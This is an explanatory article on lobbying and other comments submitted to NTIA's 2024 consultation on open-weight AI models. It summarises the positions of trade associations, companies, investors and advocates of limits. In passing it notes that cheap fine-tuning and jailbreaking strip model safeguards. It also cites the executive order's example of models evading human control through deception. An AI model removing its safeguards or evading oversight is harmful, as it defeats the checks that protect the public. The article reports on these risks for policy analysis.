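# Industry lobbying against limits on open-weight AI models in NTIA's 2024 consultation

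## What NTIA asked in February 2024, and why

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public what the government should do about powerful AI models that anyone can download. It did this through a request for comment, a notice in which a federal agency publishes questions and collects the written answers in a public file called the docket. Most of the trade associations, AI companies and investors that answered argued against limits. In July 2024 NTIA advised the President to monitor the risks and not to restrict release at that time. How much industry influenced that advice depends partly on how NTIA had framed the issue before any company responded.

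### What releasing the weights changes

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a user's question, into an output. During training, the developer feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the developer's aims. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training, which is the expensive part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of the time.

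The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through a website or a programming interface. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known example in early 2024. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, has weights that the public can download. It is less open than open-source software in the usual sense, because the developer may withhold the training data and code, and the licence may forbid some uses. Meta, for example, restricted the use of Llama 2 by companies with more than 700 million monthly users (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*).

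NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, describes what people can do with a model once its weights are released. Anyone can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new data. A user might do this to add a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, at a small fraction of the cost of building a model from scratch, and the person who does it can then distribute the altered version.

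Release is also permanent. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but it cannot delete the copies that users have already made. The French company Mistral AI released the weights of its Mixtral 8x7b model without relying on a hosting site. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control distribution.

Users can also run the model on their own machines. A hospital or a bank may want this because it keeps confidential data in-house. But the developer then cannot see or stop what users do with the model.

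Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users bypass them with carefully written prompts ("jailbreaking"), and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which can weaken safeguards in much the same way. But the developer of a closed model can respond afterwards by moderating inputs or cutting off a user, an ability developers give up when they release a model's weights.

### The President's instruction

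NTIA held the consultation because President Biden ordered it. Section 4.6 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October 2023, covers models whose weights are "widely available", for instance on the internet. Its first sentence cites both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to gather views from "the private sector, academia, civil society, and other stakeholders" on the dangers of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research (including safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both. A report to the President, with recommendations, was due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024.

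NTIA's assignment included hearing from industry and was to end in advice. NTIA had no instruction to write a rule and proposed none, so commenters had no draft text to oppose or support and argued about the general direction of policy.

The order applies to a "dual-use foundation model", and the definition has several parts. The model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw data without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy's security, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. Biden's order gives three examples of such tasks:

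- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model still counts even if it has safeguards against these uses. This clause matters a lot for open-weight models, because a safeguard that users can train away offers little assurance about what the model will do when they use it.

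The size floor tended to exclude the image generators behind the best-documented harms of open models, which Bommasani and colleagues had found to be sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. These generators take far fewer resources to train than the large models that licensing proposals were meant to cover. NTIA may have noticed the mismatch, since it wrote that it remained interested in models outside the formal scope.

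Separately, section 4.2 of the order required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. This rule, known as a compute threshold, did not limit the release of models, though several commenters later treated it as a possible template for a limit. The order is no longer in force; AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct.

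### The nine questions

NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), devoted three paragraphs to the benefits of open weights, then one to the risks. NTIA wrote that open models could spread access to AI among people and firms with fewer resources, speed up research in medicine and other sciences, and let outside experts scrutinise systems that affect people's rights and safety. They could also promote competition in markets that depend on AI, and innovation might suffer if a few large organisations controlled access. The agency suggested that open models could help people resist authoritarian regimes and so serve US foreign policy. The paragraph on risks mentioned deliberate misuse, failures of oversight, the falling cost of fine-tuning, fake intimate images, mass disinformation, and the possibility of attackers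 using open models to work out attacks on closed ones.

Industry later made many of the same points about benefits that NTIA had made in its February request, but at greater length. Because NTIA published these points first, their reappearance in its July report is poor evidence that industry put them there.

Nine numbered questions followed, most of them with several parts. In Question 1, on definitions, NTIA asked whether a model's weights become "widely available" when 10,000 entities hold them, when a million do, or when they are openly published. NTIA also asked how long open models take to match a closed model after its release, and whether that gap would change. The gap matters for policy because it gives a government time to study a capability in closed models before everyone has it. NTIA later called this time the policymaking runway.

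Questions 2 and 3 covered risks and benefits, and question 4 covered other components, such as training data, whose release might change those risks or benefits. In question 5, the agency asked which tests reveal a model's dangers, whether safeguards can still work after the weights are released, and whether anyone can regain control over weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. Question 6 covered law and business: the lessons of open-source software, the effect on competition, and the merits of different licences.

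Question 7 has the most parts and deals most directly with policy. NTIA asked what measures could "reliably prevent wide availability" of a model's weights, or limit their use. It also asked whether hosting services should refuse models that fail safety standards, whether particular people should have no access at all, and what role the government should play in "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights". NTIA therefore raised both support and restriction from the start without saying which it preferred, and companies that argued against limits were answering its question.

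Question 8 covered longer-term issues, including whether a compute threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be a useful long-term measure of risk, particularly for open weights, or whether another measure would last better. In Question 9, NTIA asked for comments on anything it had missed.

### Marginal risk

In question 2, NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of "non-public model weights" and, for security threats, with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources". These comparisons concern marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technologies already pose. For example, if an open model can give accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on Wikipedia, the model may add very little to the danger.

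The notice does not use the term "marginal risk", but the idea was already in circulation. In a December 2023 policy brief, Bommasani and colleagues, most of them academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, had called marginal risk the "critical question", with the same two points of comparison, and had judged the evidence for it "quite limited". NTIA cited that brief in its notice, but for a point about transparency and outside oversight. While the docket was still open, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, publicly asked how "those marginal risks compare with closed models", according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open Weight AI Models*.

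The fuller treatment came from Kapoor and colleagues on 27 February 2024, the day after the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Nine of the brief's ten authors were among the paper's 25. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness at Columbia, describes the paper's method as following up the brief's recommendation. An analyst using it takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

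1. Say who the attacker is, what resources they have and what they would do.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies with this list and found six incomplete. They also tried the method on two cases, with different results. They judged the marginal risk low at the time for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for faked intimate images, because open models could be fine-tuned to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models, and defences looked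 hard to build.

Thin evidence suits opponents of restriction because it leaves those who see a danger to prove it. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study was insufficient on its own to show an increased risk, but not necessarily flawed. They added that their method could not weigh risks against benefits, and so could not settle whether to release a model, and that it did not account for dangers nobody had yet thought of.

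Academics rather than companies led both papers on marginal risk, and NTIA had built the comparison into its questions before the docket opened. But the February paper had co-authors at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, all of which later filed their own comments. The paper carries the usual notice that its views are not necessarily those of its authors' employers. Research and advocacy were not clearly separate here, since some of the same people did both.

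### Thirty days to answer

NTIA (2024) announced the consultation on 21 February. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 26 February, with a thirty-day comment period ending on 27 March.

In a letter to Davidson dated 14 March, roughly halfway through the comment period, four business groups asked for at least 60 more days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), also signed by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Enterprise Cloud Coalition, argued that the questions were broad and technically difficult, starting with the definition of "open".

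The associations did not get the 60 more days they asked for. In the comment that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed on 27 March, Richards (2024), a senior director there, repeated its "concerns about this RFC's short comment period", and by 5 April NTIA was announcing how many responses it had received. NTIA's schedule is enough to explain the outcome, since 60 more days would have moved the close to 26 May and left it two months to read everything and deliver a report to the President. The request does not suggest any special alarm about open weights either. Many of the same associations asked for 60 days on another consultation, in nearly the same words, in a letter to Laurie Locascio, the head of the government's standards institute, which the Chamber also published.

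The sources differ on the number of responses. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments in its notice of 5 April and gave the same figure in its July report. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362, and neither organisation explains the difference. The Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software and filed its own comment, summarised about thirty of the responses. Twelve came from companies and investors, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It put the rest under "nonprofit organizations", which covers Stanford researchers and privacy campaigners but also five trade associations, including the Chamber, SIIA and CCIA, so the headings understate industry's share.

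### Whether a docket comment is lobbying

A comment to NTIA is lobbying in the everyday sense when a business or its association writes it to move government policy its way, but federal disclosure law treats such comments differently. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 broadly defines a "lobbying contact" as any oral or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, rules, or any other "program, policy, or position" of the government. Advice to the President on open weights would fit that definition. However, the Act makes an exception for "a written comment filed in the course of a public proceeding", and another for replies to a Federal Register notice that go to the official the notice designates.

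A company could therefore send NTIA a long argument against limits without making a lobbying contact. The March letter asking for more time was probably not one either, because Congress also exempted administrative requests made without trying to influence an official. But if a company's lobbyist privately called a senior NTIA official to make the same argument, the call would ordinarily be a lobbying contact, and background research done for the call would count as lobbying activity.

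The docket would not include any record of the call. It shows what companies and associations were willing to argue in public under their own names, but it cannot rule out persuasion elsewhere. NTIA's report drew on "extensive stakeholder outreach" as well as the written comments, and two public events were only part of that outreach.

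## What the trade associations told NTIA

A trade association files one comment for many companies, so its position has to be acceptable to members with different interests. Even a single company could have competing interests in open weights. In its July report, NTIA listed Meta, Google and Microsoft among the developers that had released weights, but added that developers did not always release their most advanced models. Google, for example, had published the weights of its small Gemma models while selling access to the larger Gemini ones. Many other members trained no large models themselves and built products on those of other companies. Open weights gave them a cheaper option and some bargaining power with the sellers of closed models.

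Such a membership can easily agree that the government should neither forbid nor require a company to release its weights. Stronger positions are harder to agree on, and the five associations below differed mainly in how far they went beyond this one.

### BSA's request not to restrict open models

BSA (The Software Alliance) represents companies that mostly sell software to other businesses. In a September filing on another consultation, BSA (2024) said its members' products include cloud storage, data processing, and software for managing customers and staff. Microsoft, a longstanding member, released small open-weight models and also sold access to OpenAI's closed ones.

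BSA (2024) filed its comment on 26 March, a day before the deadline, and made the most direct request of the five. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, it asked NTIA to "avoid restricting the availability of open foundation models", to ground any policy on their risks in empirical evidence, and to encourage safeguards. In the trade press, Mitchell (2024), in *BSA Cites Benefits, Warns Against Restrictions on Open AI Foundation Models*, also reported that BSA had warned against regulatory restrictions. In July, BSA (2024) said it had argued that open models help democratise AI, increase competition, and improve transparency and resilience.

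BSA wanted the government to understand the added risk of open weights before choosing a policy. In a passage that NTIA later quoted, it wrote that the government should consider specific policy options "only as any marginal risk posed by such models are better understood". BSA did not deny that open weights might add risk, and its position left room for limits later.

This order of events is a problem because release is permanent. If the evidence arrives after a dangerous model is out, a limit can only apply to later models. BSA's third request, for safeguards, does not fully solve this, because users can train safeguards away. NTIA cited research from October 2023 which found that removing the safety features of one Llama 2 chat model, while keeping its performance intact, cost under $200. Whether to wait therefore depends on how bad the first harmful release might be, and nobody in early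 2024 could predict that with much confidence.

BSA also argued that limits in one country would cut that country's regulators off from information without containing the risk. Both parts of this argument depend on weights crossing borders easily. If the United States barred the release of certain models and other countries did not, Americans could still download the foreign models, so the danger would remain. Developers would also do more of their open work in places where US officials had fewer contacts and no power to ask for test results.

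The strength of BSA's argument depends on whether foreign developers could produce equally capable models without American help. Mistral, a French company, had released a strong open model, Mixtral. But in a comment that NTIA quoted, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train models of similar performance. If American releases help foreign developers catch up, an American limit might slow them down even if it could not stop them. BSA's argument is therefore stronger against a permanent national ban than against a limit meant to delay foreign developers.

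### CCIA and ITI: a narrow rule and shared responsibility

In a press release on its comment, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members included Google and Meta, asked regulators to recognise both the risks and the benefits of "public innovation", its term for open development, without putting "a thumb on the scale" for either open or closed models. That is a weaker request than BSA's. It conflicts with rules aimed only at open weights but also, on a plain reading, with government programmes that favour open models. NTIA had asked about supporting open models as well as restricting them.

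CCIA was firmest about definitions. It called for a clear distinction between dual-use models and others "in the ultimate rule", and warned that without one, probably only the richest American developers could still release models openly. The release did not explain why, but a small developer that cannot tell whether its model falls under a rule must either pay for lawyers and testing or keep the weights private, while a large company can absorb the cost. A vague rule would push out the developers with fewer resources whom NTIA had hoped open models would help.

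CCIA referred to an "ultimate rule," although NTIA had proposed no rule. It may have been looking ahead to what the Commerce Department would do with the advice. CCIA argued as though some regulation of dual-use models was coming, and it concentrated on keeping other models exempt rather than asking NTIA to leave dual-use models alone.

The rest of CCIA's case favoured openness. According to the Open Source Initiative, CCIA said that open models could offer better security, less bias and lower costs, and that most Americans already use systems built on open-source software, knowingly or not. NTIA quoted CCIA's view that open models are "easier to understand and test", which makes them easier to govern.

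The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a global association of technology companies, was even more guarded. According to the Open Source Initiative's one-sentence summary of its comment, ITI recommended a risk-based approach because not all models pose the same degree of risk. It also called risk management a shared responsibility across the AI value chain, meaning the successive companies that train a model, adapt it, build it into a product and use the product.

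Sharing responsibility matters particularly for open weights because the developer of an open model cannot watch what later users do. A rule that made the developer responsible for every use would be very hard to obey. If the company that fine-tunes the model or sells a product with it carries part of the duty, the original developer can release weights without taking on unlimited liability. This works when the later user is a hospital or a software firm that a regulator can find, but much less well when the user is an anonymous person who wants to misuse the model.

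ITI returned to the theme in a separate consultation, on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance for managing the risks of dual-use models. According to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*, it asked the institute to set out the roles, responsibilities and capabilities of the companies involved, and to list what information each should disclose and to whom. ITI was asking for clearer duties, and a risk-based approach can include strict limits on the riskiest models. Neither account shows ITI asking NTIA to rule out limits.

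### SIIA's gradient of openness

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) had about 375 members, including academic publishers, education technology firms, financial information companies and software makers. Its members included both "upstream" developers, who train models, and "downstream" developers, who build on them. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) is 13 pages long and addresses most of the agency's questions.

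SIIA's main point was that openness comes in degrees. It used a scale from the policy brief by Bommasani and colleagues that starts with fully closed models, followed by hosted access, access through a programming interface, and an interface that also allows fine-tuning. The more open levels are downloadable weights, weights with data and code but restrictions on use, and weights with data and code without those restrictions. A developer can also open one part of a system and not another. SIIA concluded that treating the openness of weights as a yes-or-no matter would not produce useful policy, and that regulators should consider openness as one of several factors in judging a model's risk.

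The scale does describe how companies release models, and a closed model that outsiders can fine-tune shares some of an open model's risks. But making the weights downloadable is a larger step than the others, because afterward the developer can no longer withdraw access. SIIA acknowledged this, writing that once a developer has opened parts of a model it cannot "claw them back", and concluded that downstream developers must share responsibility for the risks. Someone more worried about misuse could use the same fact to argue that releasing weights belongs in a category of its own.

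SIIA was also concerned about which models the order covered. The order's definition of a dual-use model requires the model to be dangerous or easily made so, but one clause counts a model as dual-use despite its safeguards. SIIA argued that this clause should be read together with the rest of the definition. A large language model should then fall outside it, whatever its size, if its safeguards make it "extremely difficult to modify" for weapons, cyberattacks or evading human control. Otherwise, SIIA feared, every large model would come under the order's reporting duties and possibly export controls, which would harm research and innovation without measurably improving safety.

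This reading of the text is defensible, since a model that nobody can easily modify does not fit the words "could be easily modified". But it offered little practical protection for open-weight models in 2024. If a user could remove a Llama 2 chat model's safety features for less than $200, its safeguards hardly made modification extremely difficult. The exception would mostly have helped developers of closed models, who control fine-tuning.

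SIIA relied heavily on Kapoor and colleagues in its assessment of the risks. It told NTIA of their findings that some dangers, such as cyberattacks, were more speculative than proven, but that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake intimate images. It asked Congress to make creating and spreading such images a crime, in line with its general preference for regulating harmful uses rather than models. It added that closed models also had risks, because users depend on the developer's precautions and outsiders find it harder to detect bias or faulty code.

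SIIA was less consistent on competition. It praised openness for giving researchers and smaller firms access to models they could never afford to train, and for reducing concentration among the companies that build on models. A few pages later it described a "fiercely competitive market" in which barriers to building and training models had already fallen considerably. If the second description is right, open weights matter less for competition than the first implies. Making both claims suits an association whose members include sellers of both open and closed models, because together they imply that open weights are valuable and that the sellers of closed models have no market power that a government needs to correct.

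SIIA opposed broad limits on open-weight models but accepted some restrictions. It supported staged release, licences that limit who may have the weights, and bans on particular uses, though as measures for developers to adopt. It also accepted direct government oversight, provided that this covered only models within a "narrow definition of dual-use", and left open what the government might do about those few models.

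### The Chamber's appeal to sound science

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses in general, most of which use AI rather than develop it. Its letter of 27 March (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024) emphasized small firms, citing the Chamber's own survey, in which 71% of small businesses planned to adopt the latest technology, including AI. The letter is much shorter than SIIA's comment, and the Chamber blamed its brevity on NTIA's refusal to give the Chamber and three other groups more time.

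In the best-known line of its comment, the Chamber asked NTIA to base its decisions on "sound science and not unsubstantiated concerns" that open models increase the risk to society. It also asked NTIA to keep the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, because a wider one could burden researchers and developers whose models do not meet the current definition. The Chamber wanted NTIA to focus on marginal risk, which it said depends on context, and to use the same terms as the G7 governments and industry bodies.

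In its letter, the Chamber did not ask NTIA to reject a ban or any other restriction on releasing weights. Its warning about unsubstantiated concerns suggests that it would have opposed one, but unlike BSA, it did not say so. The Chamber also told NTIA that developers can have "valid reasons" for not releasing code, datasets or weights. This position protects companies with closed models from pressure to open them.

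The evidence in the Chamber's letter is thin. The Chamber supported its line on sound science with a link to the website for Kapoor and colleagues' paper. That paper does support the complaint about weak studies, but its finding on fake intimate images also supports at least one of the concerns. The Chamber left out this finding, which SIIA mentioned.

A second citation has a larger problem, because its source is about a different subject. The Chamber wrote that access to weights can improve safety and security through greater transparency, "allowing flaws to be quickly identified and patched". It cited *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which looked for a way to make open models resist harmful fine-tuning. During training, the researchers simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a harmful task, then adjusted the starting weights so that the attack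 would work badly while a useful task still worked well.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. Recognising a person's profession was the useful task, and recognising gender stood in for the harmful one. Attackers who fine-tuned the protected model did about as badly at recognising gender as if they had started from an untrained model. An older, simpler protection method had no visible effect. The team called the work a first step that researchers still had to extend to more tasks and larger models.

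The paper supports only part of the Chamber's argument. Henderson and colleagues granted that wider access makes models easier to audit and understand, but in the same sentence they wrote that unrestricted availability "comes at some cost to safety". They did not study whether outsiders find flaws quickly or whether anyone fixes them. Several of their examples show openness weakening safeguards. Users could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a few lines of code, and someone fine-tuned an open language model on posts from the forum 4chan and set it to post there.

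Patching also works differently for weights than the Chamber implied. A developer can publish a corrected model, but people who prefer the flawed version can keep it. SIIA drew a lesson similar to the Chamber's from open-source software, which it thought openness had made safer, but added that a model's risks differ from those of software.

Henderson and colleagues' work matters more for SIIA's argument about safeguards than for the Chamber's argument about patching. If their method worked on large models, a developer might release weights that were very hard to adapt for dangerous uses, and SIIA's exception would then cover some models. In March 2024 the method was still a laboratory result on a tiny model. NTIA cited the paper in July, in a note qualifying what safeguards can do.

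On 14 May, before NTIA had reported, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took its complaint to Congress in a statement to the House subcommittee that oversees the agency, for a hearing on NTIA's budget. Most of the statement concerns broadband and radio spectrum, and in it the Chamber accuses NTIA of encouraging "regulatory overreach" by the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator. In a single section on AI near the end, the Chamber repeated the benefits of open-source AI and the claim about flaws, warned that the short comment period could lead to "misinformed conclusions", and asked for more chances to give feedback.

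A complaint to the legislators examining an agency's budget has some influence, but on open weights the Chamber used its complaint to ask for more consultation. It did not ask the subcommittee to oppose restrictions, and it left out its March points about sound science and definitions.

### The case against a compute threshold

SIIA and the Chamber both objected to singling out models by the amount of computation used in training. When NTIA asked about the order's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, SIIA answered that thresholds should rest on "qualitative metrics rather than FLOPs" (floating-point operations). It argued that as technology advances, a model above the threshold may turn out to be less dangerous than one below it.

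The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted measures, but quantitative ones that draw on benchmarks and evaluations, which test what a model can do. Its letter mistakenly gives the threshold's unit as floating-point operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed, whereas the threshold counts the total number of operations in a training run. The error does not affect the argument, though it suggests haste.

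There was good evidence that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. NTIA's report gives two examples of models that fell below the order's floor of tens of billions of parameters, another measure of size. Evo, a model for designing DNA, had 7 billion parameters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that within a month of Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about viruses that infect humans. The largest version of the image generator Stable Diffusion had about 3 billion parameters, and people had used offshoots of Stable Diffusion to make pornographic images of real people without their consent.

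These examples support the associations' premise more than their goal of avoiding limits. If small models can be dangerous, a compute threshold misses some dangerous models as well as covering some harmless ones, and a regulator that replaced it with capability tests might cover more models. A threshold also has a practical advantage that neither association discussed. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, while a capability test needs a model to test and, if badly designed, may miss capabilities that users later discover. A government can therefore use compute as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine, even if compute is a poor measure of how dangerous each one is.

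Both associations looked to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for something better, and CCIA also asked NTIA to work with it. NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and was preparing a companion for generative AI. SIIA was taking part in that work as a member of the consortium around NIST's AI Safety Institute. Moving the question to NIST had a technical justification, since NIST specialises in measurement. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, and the industry was already taking part in its discussions.

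### The five positions

| Association | What it asked for | Opposition to limits on release |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | No restriction of open models; policy grounded in evidence of marginal risk; safeguards | Explicit, but open to review as evidence improves |
| CCIA | A clear line around dual-use models; no favour to open or closed models | Against broad or one-sided rules; expected some rule for dual-use models |
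| ITI | A risk-based approach; responsibility shared along the value chain | None stated in the published summary |
| SIIA | Openness treated as a matter of degree; a narrow definition of dual-use; no compute threshold | Against broad limits; accepted oversight of a narrow class |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | "Sound science"; the order's definition kept; tests of capability in place of compute | Implied, with no explicit request |

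## What companies, investors and supporters of limits told NTIA

Companies that filed their own comments did not need wording that every member of a trade association could accept, and most took positions that fit what they sold. Some went further than any trade association by asking NTIA to leave even the most capable open models alone. Others described conditions under which the government should step in.

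### Meta's national-interest argument

In early 2024 Meta was the best-known American company giving away the weights of large language models. It made its money from advertising and used its models inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, so it lost little by sharing them. It also got free help improving them. Meta (2024) told NTIA that it had tracked dozens of improvements, feature requests and bug reports since releasing Llama 2, and that these had led to changes in its next models.

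Meta asked the government to "minimize restrictive limitations on open source AI", mainly citing the national interest. It argued that if American companies could not release weights, other countries would supply the models that the world's developers build on, and those models might not reflect American values. It compared such limits to the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later rolled back. Chinese laboratories had already built on Llama, which weakens both Meta's argument and a similar one from BSA.

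Meta also asked NTIA to work with NIST on shared descriptions of threats and shared tests, so that developers could measure risk consistently and set thresholds. It opposed "hard law at this time" but wanted Congress to pass a law on common standards so that companies would not face different rules in each state.

Meta used phishing emails to illustrate marginal risk. Criminals wrote them long before language models existed, and they do damage only when someone acts on them, so Meta thought filters and better authentication would help more than limits on models. Meta also argued that closed models are not inherently safer, because their weights can leak. This is true but shows little, because a leak, unlike publication, may never happen, and a thief may have reasons to keep stolen weights private. The best-known leak was of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant for researchers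 but which appeared online in 2023.

Meta was more candid than the Chamber of Commerce about fixing safety problems. It conceded that they can be harder to fix in open models because the developer "can't issue patches" as it would for ordinary software, but it thought outside scrutiny more than made up for this.

Meta also told NTIA that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced". It had given only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, which generates speech, because people could use it to impersonate others. Meta added that releasing a model "might not make business sense" with training costs heading past $1 billion. It was defending a developer's freedom to decide whether to release weights, including the freedom to stop releasing them.

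### Databricks and the investors

Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, took the strongest position. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks, so the government should allow open weights "even at the frontier level", meaning the most capable models of the day. It wanted regulation to focus on consumer-facing and high-risk uses and to place the duties on whoever deploys the model.

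Databricks had an open model to promote, DBRX, which it launched on 27 March, the day comments were due. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources its own large language model, DBRX* (2024) reported that the company was giving the model away to draw customers from commercial alternatives. Databricks' proposal would have placed many of the duties on those customers. Its argument about frontier models is also weaker than its argument about existing models, because nobody had measured the risks of frontier models that did not exist yet.

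The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) urged NTIA to be wary of general claims that open models are especially risky, above all from "AI companies seeking to insulate themselves from market competition", in the Open Source Initiative's words. In a later comment to the US competition authorities, a16z (2026) described itself as an investor in technology companies, including AI companies, and a supporter of open markets in which start-ups can thrive. Start-ups that build on free models need less capital and do not depend on a supplier that may become a competitor. In December 2023, a16z led a large investment in Mistral, the French developer of open models.

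The suspicion was reasonable, since new rules tend to burden small developers most, as CCIA had also warned. But a claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it, and a16z profited from the opposite claim. The strongest calls for limits came from nonprofits that sold no models.

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, said that a growing number of start-ups were using open models. Uber, which buys technology in this market, argued that accountability requires widely available source code and data as well as weights.

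### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft could earn money from both open and closed models. It offered its own small open models and OpenAI's closed ones, let customers run Llama 2 on its cloud service, and had invested heavily in OpenAI. Accordingly, Microsoft (2024) recommended assessing the risks of any model, open or closed, before release. Like SIIA, it treated availability as a matter of degree. Where wide distribution made a risk worse, it suggested releasing a model in phases, so that the developer could watch for problems while few people had the weights.

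Microsoft did not request restrictions in 2024, but it did not oppose limits on principle and was more willing than Meta to describe them. It wrote that if a highly capable model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the potential harm might be so large that the same government response would be warranted however widely the model was distributed. The responsible agency would define which capabilities could trigger export limits or licensing of the model or the computers running it. Microsoft added that better testing might one day reveal an "urgent need to limit" the distribution of a model's weights.

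Microsoft's most specific worry was about existing export law, which exempts "published" technology, meaning technology available to the public without limits on distribution. Microsoft feared that some open models might not qualify because their licences forbid harmful uses. A developer that tried to prevent misuse could then face export controls that a less careful developer would avoid.

Google, which likewise offered both open and closed models, asked for a "rigorous and holistic assessment" of benefits and risks, according to the Open Source Initiative. NTIA quoted Google's view that a binary choice between open and closed "fails to capture important nuances". Treating openness as a gradient suits a company with products at both ends, but NTIA quoted the same idea from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

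### OpenAI and the state-linked hackers

OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and had more to gain than most companies from limits on free competitors, but it did not ask for such limits. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open weights and models sold as a service, and noted that it had released the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and Whisper, a speech recognition model. It had begun offering its models through a programming interface in 2020 partly to earn money and partly because this made it easier to respond to misuse.

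OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had recently found and disrupted hackers linked to several governments who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. It said this "would not have been possible" if it had released the models' weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI.

NTIA drew a different lesson in its July report. It observed that the hackers had used closed models, which suggests that adversaries may choose closed models even when open ones are available. That is a fair point about how much a ban on open weights would have achieved in this case, but it does not address OpenAI's point about control. The hackers may have preferred GPT-4 because it was better than any open model in early 2024, and that preference could disappear once open models caught up. It is also unclear what the hackers did after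 OpenAI cut them off, and nobody was in a position to see it if they moved to an open model.

OpenAI proposed a duty of care for developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a future model. They should assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe and reduce any high risk before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. OpenAI would exempt developers of cheaper models, arguing that the tests could use up a substantial part of a small budget and that the risk was relatively low. For open models, it wanted the tests to include fine-tuning of the kind a malicious user might attempt. This would place a heavier burden on open developers, who also cannot rely on safeguards outside the model, such as account bans.

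### Those who wanted limits or stronger checks

The clearest request for a limit came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended that the government improve its forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive and prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Unlike Microsoft, the group singled out the release of weights. Its proposal would not have restricted most open models, so how far it differed from the more cautious companies depended largely on who would decide which models were high-risk, and when.

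The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds and require precautions based on a model's test results. It also warned that overly restrictive rules could concentrate the market and make safety problems harder to monitor.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pressed for stronger checks because of biological risks. It gave NTIA a concrete example by describing how quickly someone had retrained the DNA model Evo on human viruses. NTIA noted that a language model mostly passes on existing information, whereas a biological design tool may produce new information. The usual test of marginal risk, which compares a model with a search engine, therefore works less well for design tools.

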